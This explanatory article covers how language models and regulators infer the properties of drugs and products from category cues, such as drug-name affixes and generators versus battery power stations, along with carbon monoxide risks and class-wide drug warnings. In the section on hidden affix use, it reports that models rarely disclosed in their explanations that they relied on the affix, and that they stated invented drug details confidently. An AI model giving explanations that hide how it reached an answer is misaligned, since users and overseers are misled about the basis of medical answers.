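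| Drugs out of 653 | Olmo 3, multiple choice | Olmo 3, open question | Qwen2.5, multiple choice | Qwen2.5, open question | Meditron3, multiple choice | Meditron3, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affix-driven | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 | 204 | 39 |
| Drug-specific | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 | 152 | 97 |
| No signal | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 | 242 | 474 |
| Unique part or mixed | 34 | 67 | 40 | 98 | 55 | 43 |

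In Ai2's summary, the affix-driven share for Olmo 3 is 12 to 18 percent. "No signal" doesn't necessarily mean that a model doesn't know the drug. Meditron3 has 474 no-signal drugs in the open questions largely because it answered yes to almost everything, including nonsense. Ignorance is a more likely explanation for the other two models, since in the multiple-choice task they picked the right definition for only 21 and 13 percent of their no-signal drugs, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing at random among four options.

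The models identified a drug's class almost as well from its affix as from knowledge of the drug itself. Olmo 3 chose the right definition for 74 percent of its affix-driven drugs and 76 percent of its drug-specific ones, and Qwen2.5 did slightly better on affix-driven drugs than on drug-specific ones. Olmo 3 showed a larger gap on questions about treating a condition, where it accepted 59 percent of affix-driven drugs as real, compared with 70 percent of drug-specific ones. This fits the Hovilpri example, in which the name gives the class and little else. The open task is a crude measure, though, because a model could pass by accepting that a drug is real while getting its effects wrong.

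Olmo 3's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each drug name occurs in it. According to Ai2, the rarer the drug, the more Olmo 3's answers seemed to depend on the affix. The paper supports this for the multiple-choice task, where the rank correlation between frequency and affix score was a weak −0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the open questions, the correlation was −0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence is more consistent for knowledge of the whole name, which rose slightly with frequency in both tasks.

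A drug's name can evidently occur very often in a small model's training data without the model learning to tell it reliably from nonsense. Of the 653 names, 243 occur fewer than 1,000 times in the training data. But 384 drugs gave no signal in the multiple-choice task, so at least 141 of them have names that occur 1,000 times or more.

### Hidden use of the affix

A user could allow for guesses based on the name if the model's explanations disclosed them, but they rarely do. The researchers gave the three small models 70 affix-driven drugs and asked them to explain their choice of definition. In total, the models chose the right definition 172 times, and only 7 of those explanations mentioned the affix. With fictitious versions of the same drugs, where the affix was the only clue, the models chose the matching definition 109 times and mentioned the affix 22 times. Olmo 3 accounted for 12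 of those mentions. The explanations are therefore poor evidence of how these models reached their answers.

The models usually don't sound uncertain when they guess, either. When Gemini 3 Flash treated a fictitious drug as real in the open questions, it expressed some uncertainty in 1.8 percent of its answers. Olmo 3 did so in 27 percent and Meditron3 in 34 percent.

When models answered confidently about a fictitious drug, much of the content came from real drugs. The researchers checked 70 such answers claim by claim. In 22 answers, every claim was traceable to a real drug. Another 33 mixed traceable claims with fabricated ones, and the remaining 15 had no traceable claims. The models often treated the fictitious name as another name for a real drug and then described that drug.

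The same thing can happen with a real drug. When the researchers asked Olmo 3 whether antazoline is effective for allergic conjunctivitis, an eye allergy, it described antazoline as a drug that constricts blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. Antazoline is an antihistamine, which blocks the body's allergic response. Olmo 3 then recommended antihistamines, antazoline's own class, as the best treatment instead. It also warned people with high blood pressure against antazoline, presumably because naphazoline constricts blood vessels.

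The affix score for antazoline was 2.27. A score above 1 means that made-up names ending in -azoline raised the probability of a yes more than the real name did. Olmo 3 seems to have had little information about antazoline apart from its affix, which is ambiguous. *International Nonproprietary Names (INNs)*, a list of class affixes on the website Drugs.com, defines -azoline as "antihistaminics or local vasoconstrictors", meaning drugs that narrow blood vessels where they are applied. The model could have interpreted the affix correctly and still chosen the wrong one of these two categories, so a careful answer would have named both.

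### The affix inside the model

To find where the affix takes effect, the researchers ran a model on a nonsense word and copied in small pieces of internal activity from a run on a name with the real affix. If a piece made the matching definition more likely, it carried information about the affix. In Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5, the strongest effects appeared at the end of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, then at the end of the prompt in later layers. The models therefore seem to identify the class in the early layers and pass it to the position where the answer begins.

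The researchers also found a direction in layer 8 of Olmo 3 that controls this behavior. In tests on fictitious drugs, pushing the model's internal activity one way along this direction made it choose "non-existent drug" for 84 percent of the names it had confidently assigned to a class. Pushing the other way made it choose the matching definition for 76 percent of the names it had confidently rejected. Pushing along random directions had almost no effect.

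A developer might want to use such a direction to stop models from treating fictitious drugs as real, but this would probably also make them deny that some new drugs exist when they do. It might be more useful to detect when a model is relying mostly on the affix and include that in the answer. Nobody has shown that this works in practice, but the affix score suggests that this reliance could be measured.

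The scores require access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and the work on internal activity covers only small models. The larger models were tested only on the two question tasks. They probably hold far more information about the 653 listed drugs, so the table can't be read as a description of them. But if a drug was approved after the training cutoff, even the largest model may have only the name to go on. It is also unclear how many affixes have a dependable effect, because the paper's main text reports that few do across different made-up names, while an appendix reports that many do. In both, the effect is strongest for certain groups of enzyme inhibitors whose affixes have narrow meanings.

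### Generators without engines

No council assigns names to power equipment, and even a safety regulator may use one name for very different machines. CPSC's *Kohler Power Systems Recalls Portable Generators Due to Shock Hazard* (2016) uses "portable generators" for machines that burn fuel, and a CPSC summary of the recall mentions their blue fuel tanks. On 3 July 2025, CPSC announced a recall of the Predator 2000-watt power station, sold by the retailer Harbor Freight. In the description, reproduced in Justia's *Recalls*, CPSC also calls these power stations "portable generators" and then adds that they run on a lithium battery.

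The power station has no engine and burns no fuel, so in normal use it gives off no carbon monoxide. A model that considered only the words "portable generators" would still warn about carbon monoxide and tell the user to put the machine outside. Knowing the brand wouldn't prevent this mistake, because Harbor Freight also sells gasoline generators under the Predator name. Following the advice in wet weather could do harm, because the large battery may need to stay dry.

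The wrong category also hides the battery's risks. Lithium-ion cells can overheat and catch fire. Of the ten battery and charger recalls that Justia lists between June and November 2025, seven were for fire and burn hazards. The list doesn't show how common such fires are, but it does show what kind of failure to ask about. Someone who thinks of the machine as a generator may worry about ventilation but never ask whether it is safe to keep charging it after a hard knock.

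Neither category would have revealed the defect. Harbor Freight's recall notice for its shops, *Predator 2000-Watt Power Station*, warns of a shock hazard in the emergency power mode. RTTNews' *Harbor Freight Tools Recalls Predator 2000-Watt Power Stations* reports that the outlet wires are reversed in that mode. The recall covered about 6,500 units, and the company had received one report of the fault and none of an injury.

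CPSC also recalled the fuel-powered Kohler generators for a wiring error and a shock risk. Both machines belong to the same category in that they have outlets that deliver household voltage. The word "generator" is therefore not entirely misleading, since it describes the machine's output, but the carbon monoxide risk depends on whether the machine burns fuel.

A single brand can also span categories. DR Power, one of the names on Generac's recalled pressure washers, also appears in Justia's list on lithium-ion battery packs for lawnmowers, trimmers and snow throwers. The brand name alone therefore doesn't show whether a machine has an engine or a battery.

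### Classifying by how the product works

The errors with antazoline and the power station have the same remedy, which is to classify a product by how it works. For a device, this means asking what it burns, stores or releases, and for a drug, what it binds to in the body. The name can suggest an answer, but a description of the parts or the mechanism should override it. In practice a model could proceed like this:

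1. List the categories that fit the name and the description, including less common ones. For "generator", these are at least a fuel engine and a battery unit.
2. For each category, state what the product would burn, store, release or bind to.
3. Find a feature that the product would have in one category and not in the others, such as a fuel tank.
4. Check the user's message, a photograph or the product listing for that feature.
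5. If it doesn't turn up, keep the rival categories open and reason from each of them, or ask.

The third step needs some care, because the most noticeable features often don't separate the categories. An electric start button seems to point to a battery, but one of the recalled Kohler models had an electric start and a fuel tank. Outlets and a rating in watts are no help, since both kinds of machine have them. A pull cord, an exhaust or an instruction to charge before first use is much better evidence. In terms of odds:

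P(fuel | clue) / P(battery | clue) = [P(clue | fuel) / P(clue | battery)] × [P(fuel) / P(battery)]

Suppose 80 out of 100 machines that users call generators burn fuel and the other 20 are battery units, so the odds that one burns fuel are 4 to 1. If the user mentions that the machine has outlets, the odds don't change, because owners of either kind are equally likely to mention them. But perhaps 60 percent of people with a battery unit would mention charging it from a solar panel, compared with 1 percent of people with a fuel generator, who might have misunderstood the product or own a panel for something else. If the user mentions this, the odds fall to 4 × 1/60, or about 1 to 15, which leaves a 6 percent chance that the machine burns fuel. Whether that is low enough to ignore depends on how much harm a mistake could do, and a mistake involving carbon monoxide could do serious harm.

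The same procedure works for drugs. Antazoline and naphazoline share an affix and both occur in eye drops, but they belong to different categories because they act on different targets. Antazoline blocks histamine receptors, while naphazoline activates receptors that make blood vessels contract. Whether pritelivir belongs with drugs like acyclovir depends on whether it needs the viral enzyme that resistant herpes viruses often lack. A model that doesn't know this should stay with the broader category "antiviral" and avoid any conclusion that holds only for drugs like acyclovir.

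Asking what a product releases can reveal categories that its name doesn't suggest. An "ozone generator" sold as an air purifier gives off ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs, even though it burns no fuel and may not contain a battery. A "heater" may have an electric element or a propane burner, and a power cord or gas cylinder usually shows which.

A product can also belong to two of the candidate categories at once. Some manufacturers sell battery power stations with a small gasoline engine that recharges them. A model that classified one as a "battery unit" because of its lithium cells would miss the exhaust, so it has to check whether a product burns fuel even when the product clearly contains a battery.

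## Deciding which safety properties the category settles

Suppose an AI model can tell from a fuel tank and a pull cord that the user's machine is a portable generator with an engine. All such generators give off carbon monoxide, many can run for several hours on a tank, some have a shut-off sensor, and a few Kohler models had a wiring error. The AI model has to decide which of these to expect in the user's machine when it knows only the category.

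### Similarity, typicality and diversity

Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *category-based induction*, and the classic experiments on it were about animals. Lance Rips (1975) told people that one species on an island had caught a new disease, and asked what share of another species would have it too. People gave higher estimates when the two species were similar and when the infected species was a typical one, so a disease of robins seemed more likely to spread than a disease of ducks.

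Daniel Osherson and colleagues (1990) collected several such patterns. They used properties that people know nothing about, so only the relation between the animals could guide the answer. Someone who learns that robins have sesamoid bones, for example, will expect them in sparrows more than in whales. Varied examples also persuade people more than similar ones. Finding a property in both hippos and hamsters is better evidence about all mammals than finding it in both hippos and rhinos.

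Osherson and colleagues explained these patterns with a formula:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity compares the known examples with the new case. Coverage measures how well the examples represent the smallest category that contains both them and the new case. It is each category member's similarity to its nearest example, averaged over the whole category. The weight α is between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person.

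Suppose there are four kinds of generator (small gasoline, large gasoline, propane and diesel) and we know that the exhaust of two of them contains carbon monoxide. If those two are the gasoline machines, the four kinds' similarities to the nearest known example might be 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which average to a coverage of 0.75. If they are the small gasoline machine and the diesel, the similarities might be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 1, which raises the coverage to 0.85 and makes this pair better evidence about generators in general.

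### Why some properties carry over and others don't

The formula is wrong to treat all properties alike. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman compared two arguments of the same form. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct it. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to expect the next man to be one.

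Goodman made the problem harder with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but projecting "green" leads us to expect that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, while projecting "grue" leads us to expect that they will be blue. Goodman answered that people have long used "green" in predictions and have not used "grue". He called words with such a record *entrenched*.

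Another of Goodman's ideas is more useful for products. If every bag of marbles opened so far from a stack held only one color, then one red marble from a new bag is strong evidence that the rest of that bag is red, even if no earlier bag was red. The earlier bags showed that color stays the same within a bag. Goodman called this kind of generalization an *overhypothesis*.

Different makes of generator produce very similar exhaust, but how long they run on a tank varies widely. Other generators are therefore a much better guide to an unfamiliar generator's exhaust than to its running time. A model trained on text about many generators could learn this difference without understanding engines.

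### Mechanism and resemblance

Understanding the engine is still better, because resemblance alone doesn't show which resemblance matters. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) give an example from animals in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. Bears and whales are likely to share an anatomical detail because both are mammals, but tigers and eagles are more likely to share a habit such as studying food before attacking it, because both are predators.

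If you know what causes a hazard, you can tell which products to compare. Carbon monoxide comes from burning fuel that contains carbon, so a machine's size, color and brand are irrelevant. A charcoal grill gives off the same gas as a generator, and a battery unit gives off none, even though the battery unit looks much more like the generator.

Knowing the cause also helps with new designs. A count of past generators is little evidence about a machine with a new type of engine, but if that engine burns gasoline, there is still reason to expect carbon monoxide. Knowing the cause also helps identify when the danger ends. The engine stops producing carbon monoxide once it is off, but what has already built up in the garage remains.

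Judging by resemblance can weaken a warning that applies to the whole category. Rodriguez and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Steven Sloman (1998) in which people applied a new fact about birds more readily to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that penguins are birds. A small, quiet generator in a plastic case might likewise seem less typical of its category than a noisy one in a steel frame. An AI model that reasons the same way could give the quiet generator's owner a weaker warning, even though both owners need the same warning.

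### How language models carry properties over

Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether language models have this habit, using four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all now far behind the best. The models read that one category was "daxable", a nonsense word, and had to say whether another was daxable too. Half of the 4,032 pairs were a category and one of its members, such as birds and robins. In the other half, the second item did not belong to the first, but the researchers often chose one that resembled it. For instance, bees are closer to birds than penguins are on a measure based on human judgments.

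The models answered correctly for 79 to 90 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance, so they used category membership. They also used resemblance, and were more likely to say yes the more similar the two items were on the human-based measure, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68. On average, Llama 3 even leaned towards yes for things outside the category that closely resembled it.

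The researchers then looked for the part of each model's internal activity that represents the judgment "B is a kind of A". They copied this part from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. With pairs chosen by the human-based similarity measure, the answer changed correctly in 80 to 85 percent of ordinary cases, but in only 63 to 67 percent of cases like the penguin and the bee, where resemblance is misleading. The drop was much smaller with a similarity measure based on how people use words. Even so, these models had evidently not fully separated membership from resemblance.

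Those models had finished training, and nobody could check what their training data contained about birds. In *Latent Taxonomies* (October 2026), Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a small world and teaching it to models during pre-training. It contained eight things with nonsense names, divided into two groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Each thing shared two properties with all the others, two with its group of four and two with only its partner. The training text never mentioned the groups and only stated which thing had which property, in sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely".

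One thing in the world also had an extra property, which the text never ascribed to its partner. The six things outside that pair each had an extra property of their own. If a model had worked out the pairs, it should find the first extra property likelier for the partner than the other six. The researchers measured this as follows:

advantage = average over sentence patterns of [log p(pair's extra property) − average log p(outsiders' extra properties)]

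All the probabilities are for the partner. If a model gave the pair's extra property 4 percent and each of the outsiders' properties 1 percent, the advantage would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. An advantage of zero would mean the pairs made no difference.

The team used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the models partway through their original training and continued it for 10,000 steps. During the first 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 texts in each batch described the invented world, which came to about 2 to 4 percent of the training text. They repeated the main experiments with three different sets of nonsense words.

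The models carried the extra property over to the partner more strongly than they carried over the outsiders' properties. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties, so the models must have worked out the groups from those. Sorting the models' internal representations of the eight things by similarity reproduced the groups and pairs perfectly in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and almost perfectly in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

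Models that had done more ordinary training beforehand generally showed a larger advantage. When all the models had the same data, bigger ones showed a smaller advantage. They memorized the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suspect that they therefore relied less on the groups. Developers normally increase the data along with model size, so this result doesn't show that today's largest models are bad at category inference. The invented world also had no exceptions or overlapping categories, unlike a shop's catalog.

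In another experiment, a prompt that grouped items differently could override the grouping the model learned in training. This is useful when a user explains that a "generator" has a battery and no engine, but dangerous when the prompt contains a shop listing that puts a gasoline machine among products for indoor use.

Both studies deliberately leave out the mechanism. Nobody can know what makes a bird daxable, so the results can't show whether a model would use a cause if it knew one. The studies also test new properties of things familiar to the model, whereas the user asks about a familiar property of an unfamiliar generator. The user's question should be easier to answer, but neither study tests this case.

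The results from the invented world suggest one source of fabrication. The models extended the extra property from one member of the pair to the other, although nothing marked it as true of both. A model might likewise assume that a generator runs for nine hours because a similar, well-known one does. If so, some invented specifications come from the same process that correctly predicts that a generator emits carbon monoxide, and developers could not remove those specifications without some risk to the correct predictions.

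### How a generator makes carbon monoxide

Gasoline consists mostly of carbon and hydrogen. When it burns with enough oxygen, each carbon atom joins two oxygen atoms and forms carbon dioxide. With too little oxygen, some carbon atoms get only one and form carbon monoxide. For octane, one component of gasoline, the two extremes are:

complete: 2 C₈H₁₈ + 25 O₂ → 16 CO₂ + 18 H₂O

incomplete: 2 C₈H₁₈ + 17 O₂ → 16 CO + 18 H₂O

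An open garage door doesn't stop a gasoline engine from producing large amounts of carbon monoxide, though someone who knows only that the gas forms when oxygen is short could easily conclude that it would. *Non-Fire Carbon Monoxide Deaths Associated with the Use of Consumer Products* (Topping, 2025), a CPSC staff report, explains the engine's output. Fuels such as natural gas, kerosene and wood can produce large amounts of carbon monoxide when they burn without enough oxygen, but tools with gasoline engines do so even where there is plenty. Small engines commonly take in more fuel than their air supply can burn completely, and fresh air in the garage doesn't correct that mixture.

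An open door does dilute the gas, but a very small amount is dangerous. Carbon monoxide binds to hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and according to Topping it does so about 250 times as readily as oxygen. After a long exposure, roughly:

hemoglobin with carbon monoxide / hemoglobin with oxygen = 250 × (carbon monoxide in air / oxygen in air)

Air is about 21 percent oxygen, so 0.084 percent carbon monoxide is enough to take up half the hemoglobin. Topping notes that healthy people generally feel nothing when carbon monoxide occupies less than 10 percent of their hemoglobin. Above 20 percent they can lose consciousness or die, although healthy adults who die typically have levels above 50 percent.

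If a generator gives off 500 grams of carbon monoxide an hour and 1,000 cubic meters of fresh air pass through the open garage in that time, the gas levels off at half a gram per cubic meter, or about 0.044 percent of the air. By the formula, it would eventually bind about a third of a person's hemoglobin. Keeping that share to 10 percent would require nearly five times as much fresh air. These numbers are only an illustration, but an open door may make the garage feel airy without making it safe. The gas can also drift into the house. In a winter storm warning, CPSC (2026) advises against using a generator even on a porch or in a carport.

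The user can't count on noticing the danger in time. The gas has no color or smell, and Topping points out that gasoline engines may not give off the irritating smoke that sometimes warns people about a wood stove. When the level rises quickly, people can pass out before they are able to leave.

How much a model can conclude depends on how broad a category it reasons from. If it knows that a product has a gasoline engine, it can conclude that the product should never be run indoors, because such engines produce a lot of carbon monoxide in normal use. Knowing only that a product burns fuel isn't enough, since any fuel-burning appliance can produce dangerous amounts of the gas, yet millions of people cook indoors on gas ranges. Whether an unfamiliar propane heater can be used indoors depends on whether it has a vent and where the manufacturer intends people to use it. Topping attributes most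 of the estimated 25 deaths from propane and similar heating in 2021 to portable heaters without vents.

### Deaths and the two safety standards

Topping estimates that non-fire carbon monoxide from consumer products killed 204 people in the US in 2021, and that generators accounted for 102 of those deaths. From 2011 to 2021, generators accounted for an estimated 858 deaths, or 78 a year. CPSC's public figure for the annual average rose from nearly 80 in early 2022 to nearly 100 in February 2026, and its information center now puts the toll at more than 100.

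The estimates come out slowly, and the newest in *Carbon Monoxide*, CPSC's list of its reports, are dated 27 May 2026 but cover 2022. They also don't give the risk of any one generator, which would require knowing how many people own one and how they use it. But they do show that the danger is real for ordinary users, and a model doesn't need the latest count to give the right warning.

In 2018, two voluntary US standards, PGMA G300 and UL 2201, added requirements to reduce these deaths. Both require a generator to shut off when nearby carbon monoxide reaches certain levels. UL 2201 also limits how much carbon monoxide the engine may emit. To compare the standards, CPSC (2022) ran more than 140,000 simulations based on 511 actual deaths, replacing the generators involved with ones that met each standard.

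Generators that met PGMA G300 would have prevented nearly 87 percent of the 511 deaths. About 67 people would still have died, and CPSC expected another 55 to need a hospital stay. With generators that met UL 2201, nearly everyone would have survived, with 3 people hospitalized and 22 treated and sent home. Their lower emissions probably explain much of the difference, because carbon monoxide builds up more slowly around a cleaner engine.

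These results apply only to generators that meet a standard. In 2022, CPSC found that hardly any generators on the market appeared to meet UL 2201, and that most models did not meet PGMA G300 either. More may meet them now. In its May 2026 hurricane season warning, CPSC tells buyers to look for the 2023 editions of both standards.

### Four kinds of property

The generator's properties fall into four kinds, according to what a model would have to rely on to infer them.

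| Kind of property | Example | What could make the inference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the mechanism | The exhaust contains carbon monoxide | The machine has no engine |
| Required by a rule | The generator carries CPSC's danger label | The rule doesn't apply to it, or the maker broke the rule |
| Usual in the category | It runs for several hours on a tank | The design is unusual, or the market has changed |
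| Specific to the product | It emits a certain amount of carbon monoxide per hour | The category gives no basis for an exact figure |

A safety property follows from a product's mechanism if the product could not do its job without that property. A gasoline generator has to burn gasoline, so it has exhaust, a hot engine and a tank of flammable fuel. It also has to deliver electricity at a dangerous voltage. These conclusions are as reliable for a generator launched yesterday as for one from 1990. The main risk of error is putting the product in the wrong category.

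Rules are less dependable because they take effect on certain dates and apply only in certain countries. The CPSC has required its danger label only since May 2007, so a new generator from a US shop should have it, but an old one from a relative's barn or one bought in another country may not. A small importer may also ignore a rule, and the importers most likely to do so may well be missing from a model's training data.

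The properties that are usual in a category are the most likely to be out of date. A model trained mainly on text written in 2022 would have good reason to think that most generators lack a shut-off sensor. But a generator may be unfamiliar because it is new, and new machines are more likely to have recent features. For products released after its training cutoff, a model should therefore give less weight to what was typical in its training data and more to how the market was changing.

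The last kind includes the exact running time, the emission rate, and any defect or recall. A model can point out that such facts exist and where to find them, often on the label or in the manual.

A property can change from one kind to another. Buyers currently have to check for a shut-off sensor, because both standards are voluntary. If nearly every manufacturer added one, it would become usual. In 2022, CPSC staff recommended that the agency continue its work on a mandatory rule, which could make the sensor a requirement for new machines. The sensor would never follow from the mechanism, because an engine runs well without one.

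The user mentioned that it is raining, and the model has just told them to put the generator outside. The category settles that water and household voltage are dangerous together, but whether this generator can run in the rain depends on the product, which is easy to miss. According to CPSC's winter storm warning, the manufacturer's instructions may call for a special non-combustible tent or advise waiting until the rain stops. Telling the user only to "use it outside" would protect them from the gas but expose them to a risk of shock. The reply should also tell them to check the manual before starting the generator in wet weather.

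### Why a sensor doesn't change the advice

Suppose the user finds a sticker on the generator that says it meets PGMA G300. If CPSC's simulations are right, the carbon monoxide sensor this standard requires cuts the risk of death in situations like those 511 by almost 90%. A model that dismissed the sensor as irrelevant would be wrong, and would give poor advice to someone choosing between two generators.

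The generator still belongs outdoors. In the garage, a working sensor would stop the engine when carbon monoxide built up, leaving the user without power. If the sensor didn't work, like those in the A-iPower generators that Consumer Reports tested, the engine would keep running and the gas could kill the user.

In its May hurricane warning, CPSC (2026) likewise tells people to look for a shut-off feature and to run generators only outdoors, with no exception for machines that have it. The simulations don't support an exception either. They estimate what would have happened to people who had already made a fatal mistake, so they don't account for the possibility that a sensor might lead more people to make it.

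So a model can answer the question about the garage without information on whether the sensor exists. It would need that information for other questions, such as which generator to buy.

### ChatGPT's hazard lists for six products

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (*Risk Analysis*, April 2025), Collier, Gruss and Abrahams of Radford University and Virginia Tech tested how well ChatGPT 3.5 could infer a product's dangers from its category alone. They asked it about fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys, without naming any brand. They ran the test on 4 November 2023, so the results describe a model that is now three years old and long outclassed.

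For each product, ChatGPT first listed the ways it could fail or injure someone. It then built a *failure mode and effects analysis*, a table that scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores shows which failures to deal with first. Finally, ChatGPT suggested remedies and advised designers, users and regulators.

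Thirteen product safety professionals returned 24 assessments of the results. They rated the failure list's completeness as good or better in 79 percent of the assessments, and its accuracy as good or better in 71 percent. But they rated the severity scores as only poor or fair in 54 percent of the assessments, and the likelihood scores as only poor or fair in about 70 percent. We would expect roughly this pattern from the four kinds of property. A model can work out from a hammer's design that the head might come off, but to score the likelihood it needs data on how often that happens.

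Several of the experts also complained that ChatGPT never mentioned the relevant safety standards or laws. It could cite some standards when the researchers asked for them directly, so the problem was partly that it left out standards it could have cited.

ChatGPT also missed some physical mechanisms. One expert noticed that it left out the pressure vessel of a fire extinguisher, the part that holds the contents under pressure and can burst. In a separate check, the researchers asked how tall a 150-centimeter person would be when standing on a 3-centimeter strawberry, and ChatGPT answered 153 centimeters. It did not acknowledge that the strawberry would be crushed until the researchers raised the point, and it then made the same mistake with a banana.

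Other advice was so general that it was barely specific to the product. One expert said the guidance on hammers would make as much sense for a steak, a car or an airplane. ChatGPT also proposed building eye protection into a hammer and keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use dry erase markers. A model that reasons from too broad a category tends to produce warnings like these, which are hard to fault individually but make the important ones harder to notice.

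The study was small, with only two assessments of window blinds and none of bath toys, and the experts didn't rate a human analyst's work for comparison. The researchers also tried GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity, and each named some hazards that the others missed. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) likewise reports weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini analyzed the risks of whole systems without human help. Current models would very probably do better on all of this, but they would face the same limit on product-specific facts. In April 2023, a recall covered 2.2 million hammers because their heads could come off. Any competent model can warn that a hammer's head might come off, but it can't tell from the category whether the user's hammer was recalled.

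## How regulators infer safety from similar drugs, devices and chemicals

Regulators also judge new products partly by older ones, and they have written rules for when this is acceptable. Records of their mistakes show where category inference tends to fail.

### Class-wide drug warnings

A US drug label can include hazards not firmly established for that drug. Under federal labelling rules, a manufacturer must list the side effects seen with its own drug and, where applicable, with others in the same "pharmacologically active and chemically related class". A serious hazard belongs in the warnings section once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even if this has not been proved.

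On 9 November 2026, the FDA required a new warning on all GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat type 2 diabetes and obesity. FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) warns of a possible increase in NAION, a rare condition that causes sudden, painless and sometimes permanent loss of vision in one eye. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) attributes NAION to reduced blood flow to the optic nerve.

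Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) describes the limited evidence behind the class-wide warning. The FDA began its review after a 2024 study at one academic eye clinic found that patients with diabetes who took semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, had about four times the risk of NAION of those on other drugs. The FDA then pooled 126 trials with 134,253 patients and found only 15 probable cases, 10 of them in patients on GLP-1 drugs. The rates were 6.4 cases per 100,000 patient-years with GLP-1 drugs and 3.8 without.

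The difference could easily be chance. Patients on GLP-1 drugs accounted for about 54 percent of the patient-years, so even if the drugs were harmless, at least 10 of the 15 cases would fall in that group about a quarter of the time. If the drugs did cause the difference, there would be one extra case for roughly every 38,000 years of treatment.

In a separate study of insurance data, the FDA found that the risk was 43 percent higher than with one group of diabetes drugs but not clearly higher than with another. The agency also reviewed animal data and found no mechanism. According to Pharmacy Times, the more rigorous published studies consistently reported an increased risk in patients with diabetes.

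The warning also covers orforglipron, sold as Foundayo, which the FDA approved this year. The insurance study can't have included it, because patients in that study started treatment between 2019 and 2024. There are case reports of NAION for every GLP-1 drug on the US market, but case reports don't show how often it occurs, and many people who take these drugs have diabetes or high blood pressure, which raise the risk on their own. The warning on orforglipron is therefore probably based largely on evidence from other drugs in its class.

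Regulators have drawn the category differently for the same hazard. In 2025, the European Union's drug safety committee linked NAION to semaglutide alone, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*. In July 2026, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration extended its warning to the whole class, Attwooll (2026) reports.

The Australian wording is a useful model for an AI system because a careful reader can tell whether a statement is about the drug or its class. For liraglutide, the TGA mentions cases with GLP-1 drugs "including liraglutide". For dulaglutide and tirzepatide, it mentions only cases in patients treated with products that have GLP-1 activity.

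### A warning from the wrong category

Ten months earlier, the FDA had asked manufacturers to remove a different warning, about suicidal thoughts and behavior, from the labels of three of the same drugs, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. The labels had carried this warning since the drugs were approved. FDA (2026) explains that other weight-loss drugs had similar warnings, which originated from reports about a variety of older medicines.

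The older medicines did not all work like GLP-1 drugs. Rimonabant, for example, blocks cannabinoid receptors in the brain. European regulators suspended it in 2008 because of psychiatric side effects. The warning had depended on what a drug was used for, so patients who took semaglutide for weight loss, as Wegovy, got the warning, but patients who took it for diabetes, as Ozempic, did not.

The FDA pooled 91 trials of GLP-1 drugs with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior compared with placebo. It also compared about 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another type of drug, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. This evidence is much stronger than what the FDA had for the warning about vision.

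The TGA, by contrast, extended its suicide warning to the whole class. Medicine Today's *GLP-1 receptor agonists* explains that the change reflected "class-level awareness" and didn't imply that the drugs cause suicidal thoughts. That may be a defensible reason for a label, but a model that read the Australian warning could easily infer that there was evidence against each drug.

An AI model therefore shouldn't treat a class-wide warning as permanent. A model trained on text from 2025 may well repeat the suicide warning and will have no information on the November warning about vision. It could make both mistakes even about semaglutide, which its training data covers extensively.

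### Cerivastatin

Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme in the liver. All of them can occasionally cause *rhabdomyolysis*, in which muscle breaks down and releases proteins that can severely damage the kidneys. When Bayer's cerivastatin reached the US market in the late 1990s, five other statins were already on sale, and millions of people were taking them safely.

Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001. Staffa, Chang and Green of the FDA published a comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the following year, using US reports of fatal rhabdomyolysis and the number of prescriptions for each drug:

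| Statin | Reported deaths | Prescriptions (millions) | Deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluvastatin | 0 | 37.4 | 0 |
| Atorvastatin | 6 | 140.4 | 0.04 |
| Pravastatin | 3 | 81.4 | 0.04 |
| Simvastatin | 14 | 116.1 | 0.12 |
| Lovastatin | 19 | 99.2 | 0.19 |
| Cerivastatin | 31 | 9.8 | 3.16 |

Cerivastatin accounted for 2 percent of the prescriptions and 42 percent of the deaths. Its rate of reported deaths per prescription was more than 16 times that of lovastatin, the next highest. The exact ratio is uncertain because doctors don't report every death and may report more of them once a drug is in the news. A later study of health insurance records (Graham and colleagues, 2004) also found a large difference. Among patients who took only a statin, cerivastatin led to 5.3 hospital admissions for rhabdomyolysis per 10,000 patient-years, compared with 0.44 for atorvastatin,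 pravastatin and simvastatin together.

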